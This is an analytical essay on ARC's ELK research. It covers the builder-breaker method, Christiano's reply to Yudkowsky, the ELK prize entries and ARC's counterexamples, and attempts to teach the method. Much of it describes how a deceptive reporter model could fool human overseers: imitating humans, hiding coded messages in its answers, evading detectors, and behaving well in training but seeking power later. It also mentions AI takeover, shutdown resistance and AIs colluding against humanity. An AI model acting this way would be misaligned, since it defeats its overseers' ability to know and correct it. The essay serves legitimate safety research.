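The clearest result is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They set the weights at random and estimate the average output over random inputs.

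Their algorithm begins with a description of the inputs in terms of cumulants, a family of statistics that includes averages, covariances and more complicated relations among several variables. It then calculates approximately how each layer changes these statistics, through to the output, without running any input through the network. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate slower and, in a wide enough network, more accurate.

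Wu and colleagues identified exactly where a simpler version of the algorithm fails. Statistics in which the same unit appears several times stay large however wide the network is, so ignoring part of them leaves an error that does not shrink as width grows. This analysis led them to two corrections. When they removed these in an experiment, the error stopped falling with width, as they had predicted. The counterexample here is a set of actual networks, so anyone can measure how badly the algorithm does on them.

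They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, the best version of the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions (the operation each unit applies to its input), but the experiments mostly use a different function common in practice. In networks 256 units wide, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the algorithm at its most detailed setting did worse than sampling.

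The results on rare events matter more for safety. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes, the algorithm estimated the probability of events as rare as 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Drawing that many samples would usually not produce even one such event. Wu and colleagues suggest that training a model against such estimates could teach it to avoid a disaster that never occurred in training.

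That would require estimates for trained networks, for which the method has no comparable guarantee. When used to train a small network to copy a random one, it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Very deep networks, narrow ones, and inputs known only from examples are also open problems. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer where training adjusts only the final weights, but it hadn't solved even that case. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs.

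The networks in this work are simpler than a modern language model. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton said the team had moved from its earlier experiments to simpler, random networks. In replies to comments on his 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of tiny ones, would be a huge milestone.

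In the post he divides the programme into two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that explaining a network is not much harder than training it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. In 2021 he had expected to know by the end of 2022 if the work was going nowhere, so the new estimate deserves some caution, although ARC now has specific networks on which it can succeed or fail.

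### How much of ELK is left

*Competing with sampling* separates two problems with training a model against a catastrophe detector. A clever model might fool the detector, and catastrophes might be too rare to find by running samples. ARC's theorems and experiments address the second problem. The first is the original ELK problem, which the post deals with in a footnote on anomaly detection. ARC has made precise a problem that grew out of ELK and matters for safety, but it has so far left out the part that made ELK hard.

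In replies to comments, Christiano says that a good estimator would never output that a model is trying to take over. But people could ask it how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimated probability should jump when the model starts trying to take over. He thinks that reliable answers to such questions would provide most of what ARC wants. The exception is a takeover that people wouldn't notice even if they investigated. There the old problem returns, because the estimator, like the human simulator, correctly predicts that everything will look fine. To cover that case, Christiano would like to define the diamond as whatever causes the usual pattern of observations. He has some thoughts about why this should work, but calls them far from a complete story.

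The standard of success has also changed. A strategy for ELK had to survive every plausible case, whereas the theorem about MLPs covers only the average over random weights. ARC hopes to extend average-case results to unusual networks by treating each one as a typical product of the process that trained it. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls many of the thoughts on this half-baked and says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that this step is difficult because an explanation has to cover a model's scheming even if the scheming contributes nothing to its performance in training, without wasting space on everything else that contributes nothing. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the organization now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

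As of mid-2026, ARC's home page kept the breaker's worst-case rule and referred readers to the ELK report for the method, but it did not describe the work as a game between a builder and a breaker. ARC acknowledged there that the rule may lead it to miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. Christiano still has test cases in mind for the finished method, including a model that plans to take over and scores well in training only because that helps its plan.

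## Whether the search answers Yudkowsky's claim

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list the month it appeared, in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (June 2022). In disagreement 27, he offered the ELK report as evidence against the claim, in point 41 of Yudkowsky's list, that nobody else could have written such a document. He wrote that the report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and that about half of the report's difficulties overlap with Yudkowsky's.

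ARC had published the report six months earlier, so it couldn't have taken the overlapping half from the list, although it could have taken some of it from Yudkowsky's older writing. For the reply to show that the builder-breaker game can do what Yudkowsky says only he can do, three things have to be true:

1. The ten difficulties are comparable to Yudkowsky's.
2. The search produced them.
3. The players didn't need Yudkowsky or other pessimists to tell them about the difficulties.

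If ARC found comparable difficulties without using the builder-breaker game, Yudkowsky would still be wrong to think that only he was finding them, but ARC's findings would not be evidence that the game works.

### Ten difficulties and their nearest counterparts

The table lists ten difficulties from the ELK report. We chose these ten and matched them with Yudkowsky's points ourselves, and Christiano might do both differently.

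| Difficulty | Where it arose | Nearest point in Yudkowsky's list |
|---|---|---|
| A model that learns from people's answers may predict what people would say instead of reporting what it knows | The breaker's reply to the baseline strategy | 19: nobody knows how to make a system aim at things in the world rather than at its inputs and rewards (close) |
| Gradient descent may acquire knowledge far more cheaply than honest AI assistants can explain it | The reply to AI-assisted science | 30: a useful AI will know things that people don't, so they can't check its plans (loose) |
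| The model that predicts best may contain no human concepts | The reply to imitative generalisation | 33: an AI doesn't think in human concepts (close) |
| If people make predictable mistakes, training favours a model that copies them | An appendix on labelling errors | 20: human raters make systematic errors, and a model can learn them (close) |
| A predictor that forecasts people already contains a model of them, which the reporter can reuse | An appendix, following an earlier essay by Christiano | None |
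| Honest translation may become longer and slower as the predictor grows, while imitation stays cheap | The replies to the penalties on complexity and computation time | 12: some problems appear only at high levels of intelligence (loose) |
| A reporter may be able to work out what people will believe before it can work out what is true | The reply to the penalty on late answers | None |
| A bad reporter can adapt to the checks that people use to catch it | The replies to the last two penalties | 27: training against a detector also favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect (close) |
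| Someone may change people's values in ways they can't recognise, even with truthful answers | An appendix on what to do with a solution to ELK | 36: an AI could exploit human minds in ways people wouldn't understand even if they saw how (close) |
| The predictor may contain parts that learn or plan, with hidden knowledge of their own | An appendix on learned optimisers | 16: training on a goal needn't produce a system that pursues it (loose) |

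Five of the matches are close, which agrees with Christiano's estimate of about half. Including the loose ones brings the count to eight. Point 12 is a loose match because Yudkowsky warns that problems may be invisible in weaker systems but doesn't say which ones, while Christiano and colleagues name a quantity that grows with the predictor and explain how it eventually makes the honest reporter lose.

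Point 16 is a loose match for a different reason, which is that it concerns goals, while the appendix on learned optimisers by Christiano and colleagues is mainly about knowledge. Yudkowsky's example is that natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes but didn't make spreading genes their explicit aim. In the appendix, the predictor might train a small model of its own, and the reporter might learn to question that model through an inner reporter that answers as a human would. The human simulator problem would then return in the inner reporter. ARC does research to avoid training its reporters naively, but a reporter trained only to score well is under no pressure to avoid naive training of its inner reporter.

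The difficulty about changing people's values arises even if somebody solves ELK. People today can't judge the distant future, so Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI could let them defer to their future selves. I would ask the AI what happens to different possible versions of me over the next 24 hours, such as whether each has eaten and is unhurt. Using its truthful answers, I would choose the version I most trust. That version would choose the next, and after many steps somebody might understand enough to judge what the AI should do with the world.

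Suppose I watch a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later I decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote my time to making them. Nothing happened that I would have recognised as harm, so truthful answers to my questions would not have warned me.

### Whether the difficulties are comparable

Yudkowsky might answer that ARC's difficulties are real but not central. He said something like this to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had offered further difficulties in the comments under Yudkowsky's list. Hubinger thought that any overview of AI safety involves trade-offs and depends on what its author thinks is most important. Yudkowsky encouraged him to expand his comment into as long a post as he could, and thought many people could benefit from a list of 100 noncentral difficulties. But he added that he had,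 to a noticeable extent, been trying to list more central difficulties than Hubinger's.

Christiano's view is closer to Hubinger's. He thinks the ideas that the list treats as important reflect Yudkowsky's own intellectual focus. If that is the whole explanation, nobody can settle whether the two sets are comparable, because each author will find his own set of difficulties more central.

A better test is how many strategies a difficulty defeats. Hubinger used a version of this test on point 4, where Yudkowsky argues that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because more and more groups will become able to build it. Hubinger dismissed the point as an objection to only one bad plan. Another commenter thought he had missed its general lesson, that researchers have to solve alignment within a time limit. People can disagree about the results of this test too, but they can at least argue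 about particular strategies.

By this test, some of ARC's difficulties are as central as most of Yudkowsky's. If gradient descent acquires knowledge much more easily than people can absorb it, then debate, iterated amplification and every similar proposal leave people ignorant of things the AI knows. The difficulty about missing human concepts affects any plan in which people have to find how a model they didn't design represents a diamond or a person. But Yudkowsky could fairly call one of ARC's other difficulties noncentral. The reporter that works out what people will believe before it works out the truth defeats only one kind of penalty, which ARC had chosen partly because it was simple enough to explain.

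The reporter's reuse of the predictor's model of people is also less central than it looks. Preventing this would bring little progress, because the reporter could still build its own model.

We can conclude very little from the numbers ten and twenty, because they depend on how each author divides up the subject. The table has separate rows for imitating people's answers, copying their mistakes and reusing the predictor's model of them, though all three are about how training might produce a human simulator. Yudkowsky also divides the subject inconsistently, introducing point 17 as a more general version of point 16, and point 19 as a more general version of point 18.

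Christiano also claimed that the difficulties are equally severe, which could mean that they would do as much damage or that they are as likely to occur. The claim is reasonable if it is about damage. Christiano and colleagues say that every counterexample to an ELK strategy can be traced back to a situation in which a powerful AI deliberately and irreversibly takes power away from humanity. They imagine AI systems building a factory in Tanzania that is so complicated that people can't tell whether it is making tiny drones that will try to kill everyone. Nobody they had spoken to thought that ELK could be a real problem in practice and still be safe to leave unsolved. The optimists expected either that it would be easy or that people could get by with weaker AI until something better came along.

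The two documents make different kinds of claim about likelihood. Yudkowsky argues that the techniques people have now will almost certainly lead to everyone's death. He says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because that would be a great improvement on what he expects. A breaker, by contrast, only has to describe a case that could happen. A reader can therefore accept all ten of ARC's difficulties and still think that most of them will never occur, but can't be that relaxed after accepting Yudkowsky's list as he means it.

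### How much of alignment ELK covers

One could also object that all ten difficulties concern a single problem, while Yudkowsky's cover the whole of alignment. Christiano and colleagues argue that much of the whole is contained in ELK, and use a deliberately silly example to explain why. Suppose the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and score them from 1 to 10 for deliciousness. Once the AI, called Cakey, is clever enough, it launches a coup and forces people to rate every cake 10 for the rest of time. They hope to get Cakey's skills without its ambitions in four steps:

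1. Search for instructions that would let people, with AI help, bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. Use ELK to make sense of the instructions, since the most useful ones might just tell people to run an opaque physics simulation.
3. Have people score possible futures by whether humans in them are safe and still free to decide what they want.
4. Train a new AI to pursue those scores.

Christiano and colleagues think much of this plan's difficulty lies in ELK, the second step. They call the plan rough and expect to change it. Even if every step went perfectly, the new AI might behave well in training and seek power afterwards. This danger is similar to Yudkowsky's point 16. Christiano and colleagues hope the techniques needed for ELK would help with it, because both problems involve choosing an honest model over another that scores equally well in training.

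Christiano and colleagues deliberately left out several problems, including the complexity of human values, the incentives of powerful optimisers, and what it would mean for an AI to accept correction. Yudkowsky's list includes some of these topics. In point 23 he reports that MIRI tried and failed to describe a coherent agent that would let people switch it off without trying to get itself switched off. In points 34 and 35 he argues that several superintelligent AIs could cooperate and exclude humanity. None of the ten difficulties resembles these points. Christiano and colleagues expect some of the omitted problems to come up during work on ELK, and think it is hard to say what a solution should look like until there is a concrete situation that needs one.

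Christiano claimed only ten difficulties and a partial overlap, so the omissions don't make him wrong. The ELK report shows that other people can find several difficulties as broad as Yudkowsky's and describe them more exactly than he does. But Yudkowsky asks in point 41 for someone who could have written the whole list, and the report isn't evidence that its authors could have written the points about shutdown or about AIs cooperating.

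### What the search produced

Six of the ten difficulties in the table appear in the report as the breaker's replies to a strategy. The other four come from appendices, and at least two of those were already familiar, so the game can't be credited with finding them. Christiano and colleagues say that alignment researchers had discussed learned optimisers extensively, and that some authors had treated labelling errors as the core obstacle to training an honest reporter.

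The appendices do show the same habit of attacking one's own proposals. To deal with the paperclip advertisement, Christiano and colleagues start by noting that manipulation is rare unless somebody chooses it carefully. I might have watched many different advertisements, and beforehand I don't much care which one I see. In almost all of the resulting futures, I think a world full of paperclips is pretty bad. The AI could therefore distrust a conclusion that I reach in only one of many futures that looked equally good to me in advance. It wouldn't have to explain how the advertisement worked, or even detect that anyone had manipulated me.

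Christiano and colleagues then describe a case in which this rule fails. Suppose that slightly changing the composition of the air would make people gradually lose their minds, too slowly for an observer to notice. If most compositions had this effect, ordinary air would be the exception, and an AI that trusted the most common conclusion would side with the people who had gone mad. They respond by having the AI give extra weight to the conditions that humans are adapted to. Nobody plays builder or breaker in this appendix, but they do find a counterexample to a proposal and then repair the proposal. The general worry about manipulation is old, but the case about air is a counterexample to a particular remedy, so this way of working probably did produce it.

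They treat learned optimisers in the same way. One idea is to do nothing special and hope that whatever makes the outer reporter honest will make the inner one honest too. They are somewhat sceptical, because a model that reasons about how to get a low loss can probably tell whether a scene could have appeared in its training data. It might then answer honestly whenever people could have checked and behave quite differently when they couldn't. The search found this reason why one simple response might fail, though it didn't discover that models might contain optimisers.

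The game's best result is the difficulty about how much work it takes to explain knowledge, because it is broad and the search seems to have led to it. The breaker reached it by granting that debate and amplification work and asking what could still go wrong. Yudkowsky says in point 30 that people can't use their own knowledge to work out all the results of a powerful AI's plan. A builder could answer that honest AI assistants will teach people what they need to know. The difficulty ARC found is a reply to that answer, so it goes a step further than Yudkowsky's point.

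The counterexample also depends on an unproven assumption about resource requirements. Christiano and colleagues say a builder might still find a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Such an argument would undermine the counterexample, and with it the best case that the game has found a hard problem.

### Where the difficulties came from

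The most central of the ten difficulties were not new. "Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems" is the first account of ontology identification that Christiano and colleagues know of, and it proposed a possible solution. They say that readers who think ELK is important should give significant credit to researchers at MIRI. They also consider ontology identification essentially equivalent to the "pointers problem", which the researcher John Wentworth has written about. The pointers problem is to work out what in the real world, if anything, corresponds to the hidden variables in an agent's model.

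The history of the human simulator is even more awkward for Christiano's reply, because Yudkowsky had already described essentially the same counterexample in "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". Christiano and colleagues call this counterexample the central difficulty for both ontology identification and ELK. Yudkowsky had focused on labelling errors and on the fact that a predictor's model of the world would include its human overseer. Reuse of the predictor's model of people has no match in his 2022 list, but it was implicit in that earlier essay. So a difficulty with no match in the list isn't necessarily one that ARC found without him.

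Christiano and colleagues relate the method itself to Yudkowsky's 2015 essay "Methodology of foreseeable difficulties". They say they are more interested than he was in how to do research from day to day, and more willing to consider strange and unlikely counterexamples. They also don't claim that anyone has to use their method to align powerful AI. The connection makes it harder to treat ARC as a test of what people can find without Yudkowsky, though it doesn't mean they got the method from him.

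Christiano has said that he had been around MIRI for a long time and that he had rediscovered things other people already knew. Rediscovering a known problem could still be good evidence for the game, as long as the player didn't already know about the problem. But Christiano knew roughly what many of the problems were. When he arrives at ontology identification, an outsider can't tell whether he found it by playing the game or recognised a problem that people around him had discussed for years.

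ARC's additions to these old problems were modest. Earlier writers often wanted a translation between the AI's concepts and human ones that would hold up in unfamiliar situations, and some were interested in what happens to an agent's goals when its picture of the world changes. Christiano and colleagues considered only cases as clear as tampering with a camera, and only models trained by gradient descent. They also assumed less about whether such a model would contain anything like a tidy picture of the world. They describe the focus on gradient descent as mostly a difference of framing, though they expect it to suggest some new approaches.

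Christiano and colleagues did change the order in which to attack the problem. They set aside labelling errors and reuse, and looked first for a reason why training would prefer the honest reporter. Yudkowsky says in point 41 that finding and fixing the flaws in his list would take the same ability as writing it. Correcting the emphasis of his earlier essay is at least similar work, but Christiano and colleagues call the shift away from reuse a small step forward. They say that they and Yudkowsky merely made different predictions about which part of the problem to work on first.

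The counterexamples to ARC's penalties are much better evidence of independent discovery. Yudkowsky had the general idea that training against a detector teaches a system to evade it, but he couldn't have told ARC how a reporter would evade a penalty that ARC had only just devised. Someone at ARC had to think of the reporter that memorises the predictor and the one that stops as soon as it knows what people will believe.

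These are also among the narrowest of the ten difficulties. Yudkowsky or other researchers had already described most of the ones closest in breadth to his, such as imitation and missing human concepts. The cost of explaining knowledge is the main exception, and one exception is weak evidence for a claim about a procedure. Christiano's reply makes it hard to believe that only Yudkowsky can see deep flaws in an alignment plan without prompting, since ARC repeatedly found them in its own plans. It gives much weaker support to the idea that the rules of the game made this possible, and none to the idea that people without Christiano's background could do the same.

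## Whether the method can be taught

A teacher of the builder-breaker game might succeed at any of three things, each harder than the one before:

- The learner can follow a known counterexample and explain why it defeats a strategy.
- The learner can break a new proposal, one the teacher hasn't discussed.
- The learner can find a difficulty that the teacher didn't know about.

A student who can explain why a large enough predictor defeats the penalty on computation time has followed a counterexample. To break a new proposal, the student might hear of a penalty for the first time and think of a dishonest reporter that would escape it, even if that reporter closely resembles an old one. Finding an unknown difficulty matters most for Yudkowsky's point 39, where he says he doesn't know how to train people to notice fatal flaws. If students found only the flaws their teachers already knew, everyone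 would miss whatever the teachers had missed. Students must also do better after the lessons than before, since a course might simply attract people who already had the skill.

### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder, offering $5,000 for any ELK strategy that handled every counterexample it had described so far. A strategy could qualify without solving ELK, as long as the breaker would have to add something new to the test case to defeat it. A strategy that ARC hadn't considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if breaking it took a new idea. ARC also offered intermediate prizes, including some for proposals that came with new counterexamples.

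ARC listed the features that had defeated earlier strategies. Entrants had to propose a strategy that would work in a world with all of them, unless they could argue that some were impossible or contradicted each other. In such a world, a robber may connect the vault's camera and controls to a convincing simulation, so that nothing people do afterwards reveals the theft. Humans may also see nothing in common between plans that lead to undetectable tampering and plans that lead to detectable tampering, so studying the robbers who got caught would be little help.

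ARC also meant the contest to teach people its methodology and "the 'game' we are playing". Its staff offered to answer basic questions and comment on rough outlines. Their one general piece of advice about breaking was to look for cases where "you get what you train for", meaning that the model does whatever minimises the announced loss.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the $50,000 prize. Several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC. Most of the proposals explored approaches ARC had also considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much they would converge.

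This convergence suggests that people who start from the same rules and counterexamples arrive at similar strategies, and that Christiano isn't the only person who can play the builder. But ARC had also guided entrants' search by advising them that better data alone probably couldn't solve ELK and that the loss function probably had to depend on the model's internal structure.

### How ARC broke the entries

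ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families and described a counterexample to each family. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary, because a theft that isn't visible in the predicted video changes the direct translator's answers but not the human simulator's.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. It randomly picks one of the worlds that a person would consider possible after watching the video, then answers as if that world were real. If people would see a 10% chance of tampering, the reporter claims tampering in a random tenth of such scenes. Its answers vary, but they contain no information about the theft. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this kind received only honourable mentions.

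Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI perform some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. ARC credited 16 people or teams with versions of this idea, more than it credited with all the other prize-winning ideas on its list combined.

ARC first replied that the reporter could hide a code in its wording. If it can phrase each answer in two ways that mean the same thing, 20 answers can encode any one of about a million messages, whether or not the answers are true. Many entrants had anticipated this. Some allowed only a few possible answers, and some required the answers to be consistent with each other.

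ARC then described a reporter that hides its message in its answers about facts the video doesn't determine. No camera in the vault shows the dark side of the moon, for example, so the reporter can give any answer about it. The builder could avoid irrelevant questions like this one, but if tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts undetermined, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The counterexample requires an efficient way to encode information in answers about these facts. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave prizes to the entries that forced it to make the assumption.

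Sam Marks, who won the largest award of the first round, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change sharply between nearly identical situations. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera. The first attempt takes one second, the next half a second, and so on, until the tenth happens between two frames and the camera misses it. Almost nothing in the world changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator says nearly the same thing about both. The human simulator says that the diamond is gone in the ninth and safe in the tenth.

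The builder therefore compares scenes in which the predictor's internal states are close together, and penalises the reporter if its answers are far apart. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes the list only slightly but can greatly change the world it describes, so the honest reporter's answers would also be far apart.

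Three entries proposed growing the predictor in small steps and training a new reporter at each step. For a simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. If every later step is small, updating an honest reporter may always be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason, since they expect a model that is honest early in training to stay honest.

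The breaker supposes that the predictor acquires a second, unrelated way of forecasting. At first the new method might contribute only 1% of the forecast, but an honest reporter needs a whole new set of definitions to translate it. Suppose these definitions take 1,000 bits and imitating people takes 100. The reporter can then save 900 bits by staying honest about the old method and imitating people about the new one. As the predictor relies more on the new method, the reporter gradually becomes less honest.

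The table shows ARC's answers to six more proposals.

| What entrants proposed | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter if it would help another model predict human behaviour | A human simulator whose workings are so scrambled that no other model can make use of them |
| Limit how many of the predictor's internal values the reporter can read | Sometimes fewer values are needed to work out what people will believe than what is true |
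| Compress the predictor's state, keeping what is needed to answer questions but not what people will see | The best compression may come from simulating people, since it can discard everything that means nothing to them |
| Alter the predictor until the reporter changes one answer, then check that its other answers make sense | A reporter that reads the alteration as a coded instruction and answers as a person would who imagined the change |
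| Let the predictor pass some of its work to an AI that reasons with human concepts, so that it gains from describing the scene honestly | The predictor describes a fictional scene with a computer in the corner, and the computer is running the calculation it wants done |
| Train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful human judges | A reporter that imitates a judge more careful than any in the series, who still misses some tampering |

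ARC's advice to breakers leads fairly directly to several of these counterexamples. If the builder rewards varied answers, random answers will earn the reward, and if the builder rewards useful answers, a code may be more useful than the truth. A student can learn to ask what would minimise each newly proposed loss. But this question helps less with Marks's proposal or the growing predictor, where ARC had to imagine another way a predictor could store or acquire knowledge.

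### What the contest shows about breakers

The contest gives little evidence about whether people can learn to break proposals, because ARC paid mainly for building and did most of the breaking itself. To win a prize, entrants had to understand ARC's counterexamples and avoid them in a strategy of their own, so the winning entries are good evidence that some people could follow the counterexamples and apply them to new material. ARC could have tested breaking directly by giving entrants each other's proposals and scoring the flaws they found. It did offer money for new counterexamples, but it didn't report how many it received.

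Readers' comments on the contest rules give a rough idea of what people had learned. One reader posted a summary of the search to check that they had understood it. Most of it is accurate, but the reader misunderstood imitative generalisation and described an extremely intelligent helper running the vault, whereas in the ELK report people adopt a better model of the world and then can't find the diamond in it. Another reader played the breaker against a strategy that ARC had already broken, the penalty on late answers. This reader thought that ARC's counterexample depended on tampering in the training data, and suggested one that didn't.

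Some of the successful entrants had unusual advantages. Holden Karnofsky submitted proposals in the first round that would have won $15,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, but he was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. He has almost no formal technical education and estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach the method, but he had also spent a lot of time discussing AI safety with Christiano. Jacob Hilton, who won one first-round prize alone and another with Holly Mandel, went on to work at ARC, but he may already have had the skill when he entered the contest.

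An ARC employee suggested using the problem as an informal aptitude test. Someone with a degree in mathematics or computer science but no background in alignment would be a "pretty good fit" for the research if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours, split equally between reading the report, clearing up confusions and working on the proposal. The employee expected many existing alignment researchers to need less than an hour. If that is right, experience makes a large difference, so people can probably learn much of the skill. But these were one person's expectations, and the test covers only the builder's role.

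Participants also learned from each other. David Dalrymple won $5,000 for an idea he had published before the contest. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have the idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize, using a standard rule for dividing credit. The rule averages what Viteri would add alone, which is nothing, and what he would add to Dalrymple's work, which is half the chance of having the idea.

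One entrant, for whom ELK was an early introduction to AI safety, later wrote that most of its value came from seeing the builder-breaker method in action. They remembered weekend retreats devoted to ELK, and guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it and quite plausibly over 500. But they took seriously the worry that having so many newcomers work on the same problem had reduced independent thinking. If so, the contest may have made people better at following counterexamples but less likely to find a difficulty that ARC had missed.

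### Workshop exercises

John Wentworth, a critic of mainstream alignment research, has taught a version of the game in which learners play the breaker. In late 2022 he ran a six-week online course for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. A participant describes the course day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*.

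On the second day, participants formed groups of two or three and opened a shared document. One person listed as many alignment proposals as they could, and the others wrote objections underneath. The first person tried to repair the proposals, the others attacked the repairs, and so on. Wentworth called the result an alignment game tree. The participant found that playing quickly required already knowing the standard proposals and their weaknesses.

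One group produced its *Alignment Game Tree* this way. In one exchange, someone proposed an AI that works for only five minutes with limited resources. The breaker replied that it could hand the task to another five-minute AI, and so on forever, or to an AI with no limit. The builder suggested making the AI want to finish within five minutes, so that delegating would count against it. The breaker asked whether defining that wish precisely would be as hard as aligning the AI.

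The endless chain is a concrete failure story, but the group's other objections were often vaguer. In four of the eight moves marked "Breaker", the group begins by asking how anyone would know that something is true, for example that an AI has acquired human values. These questions are reasonable, but ARC's rules require the breaker to describe a world and a bad model that training could produce there, and the questions don't do that. The group was also working fast, because Wentworth had asked for breadth over depth. At best, the document shows beginners breaking proposals with mostly familiar objections.

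In the fifth week, participants built a second tree and looked for failures that recurred across proposals. Wentworth calls these "taut constraints" and regards them as the core problems. This exercise comes close to teaching people to find hard problems, because participants have to work out what defeated a whole class of strategies. But he had told them to prepare by reading whatever interested them in Yudkowsky's list, especially the technical points, and in his own critiques of popular approaches. Anyone who then named a difficulty from those readings was following a known argument, and in point 41 of the list Yudkowsky excludes people who needed to see it first.

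Other exercises trained related skills. Participants read summaries of published experiments and tried to predict how each might fail to measure what the researchers thought it measured. They also wrote a mathematical definition of an agent's boundary and asked what would go wrong if people relied on it. In one exercise, Wentworth dropped a metal ball down a curved toy track on a table, and groups had to decide where on the floor to put a cup to catch it, ideally on the first try. That exercise has a clear test of success, which the game tree lacks, though it tests physics and careful measurement.

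In *MATS Models*, Wentworth describes how to help someone develop an idea that is still vague. The helper asks for examples and restates the idea, but doesn't suggest ways it could fail, because it is easy to destroy a vague idea by accident. A good breaker therefore also needs to know when to start looking for flaws, and ARC's five moves don't cover this.

The participant enjoyed many of the exercises and found some of them useful, but reported no measured improvement. Wentworth replied that many of the exercises had probably needed more time, and that different ones work for different people. Others have since used the game tree, including an organiser who came across it at a conference and arranged a session for a local group.

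MATS has measured its results more broadly. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that mentors rated how enthusiastic they were for each participant to continue their research, and 94% of participants received 7 out of 10 or higher. Participants also reported that their research ability had improved. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that former participants graded research plans in the following winter's programme, and the median score was 76 out of 100. None of these figures measures how well someone finds flaws in an unfamiliar proposal.

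Nobody seems to have run that test, although it would be easy to run. A teacher could take ELK prize entries, hide ARC's counterexamples, and ask students to find counterexamples of their own before and after a course. If some students found counterexamples that ARC had missed, that would be evidence for the hardest of the three achievements.

### Why newcomers drift to easier problems

Wentworth has since become pessimistic about training. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post from December 2024, he argues that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, whether or not they matter. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces small but tangible results, so he continues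 and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, the field fills with people who, like Bob, work on easier problems.

Alice understands why strategies for ELK fail, which a teacher of the builder-breaker game could count as a success, but she leaves because she has no new strategy to try. Teaching people to be better breakers might therefore reduce the number who work on hard problems, unless they also become better builders.

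Wentworth thinks many newcomers turn away before they get as far as Alice. In another of his examples, Carol notices that tampering with sensors can hide a failure completely, so nobody can find and correct it. She briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, perhaps by adding a simplifying assumption and claiming that the problem would be impossible without it. Christiano deliberately makes a similar move when he rules out a failure story by adding an assumption about the world. A student can't tell from the written rules whether an assumption is a sensible way to continue the search or an excuse to avoid the difficulty.

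Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He says he has tried training people instead, and now thinks there is no substitute for years of technical study. His experience teaching the game makes this important evidence, but he gives no figures. He is also judging whether people can make progress on hard problems, which is a higher standard than whether they can find them.

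Reviewers have disagreed about the post. One wrote that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS participants, and that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Another found his account of flinching away insightful, but thought that researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity and taste.

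A commenter who thought more highly of ELK and debate than Wentworth did argued that he was giving up on them too early. In their view, worst-case objections don't rule out a combination of imperfect methods, just as the difficulty of the general travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) doesn't rule out a fast solution for some kinds of map. The commenter wanted more people to learn the builder-breaker game and praised Wentworth's workshops for teaching it, but thought the skill the field most lacked was turning the game's moves into experiments on the most advanced language models.

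Testing counterexamples by training models would also help with teaching. In the pen-and-paper game, a student who describes a bad reporter can only find out whether it is a good counterexample by asking someone more experienced, and may learn to imitate the teacher's taste. If the student can train a model and see whether the bad reporter appears, the result doesn't depend on the teacher's opinion. However, students would get the most practice on failures that today's models can already display.

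### AI systems as builders and breakers

AI systems might be able to play the game even if few people learn to. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that judging the results is one of the main obstacles to automating alignment research. For some tasks, people only have to check whether a number went up. In ordinary science and mathematics, they can check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He considers humanity's record of reaching agreement in such fields much weaker.

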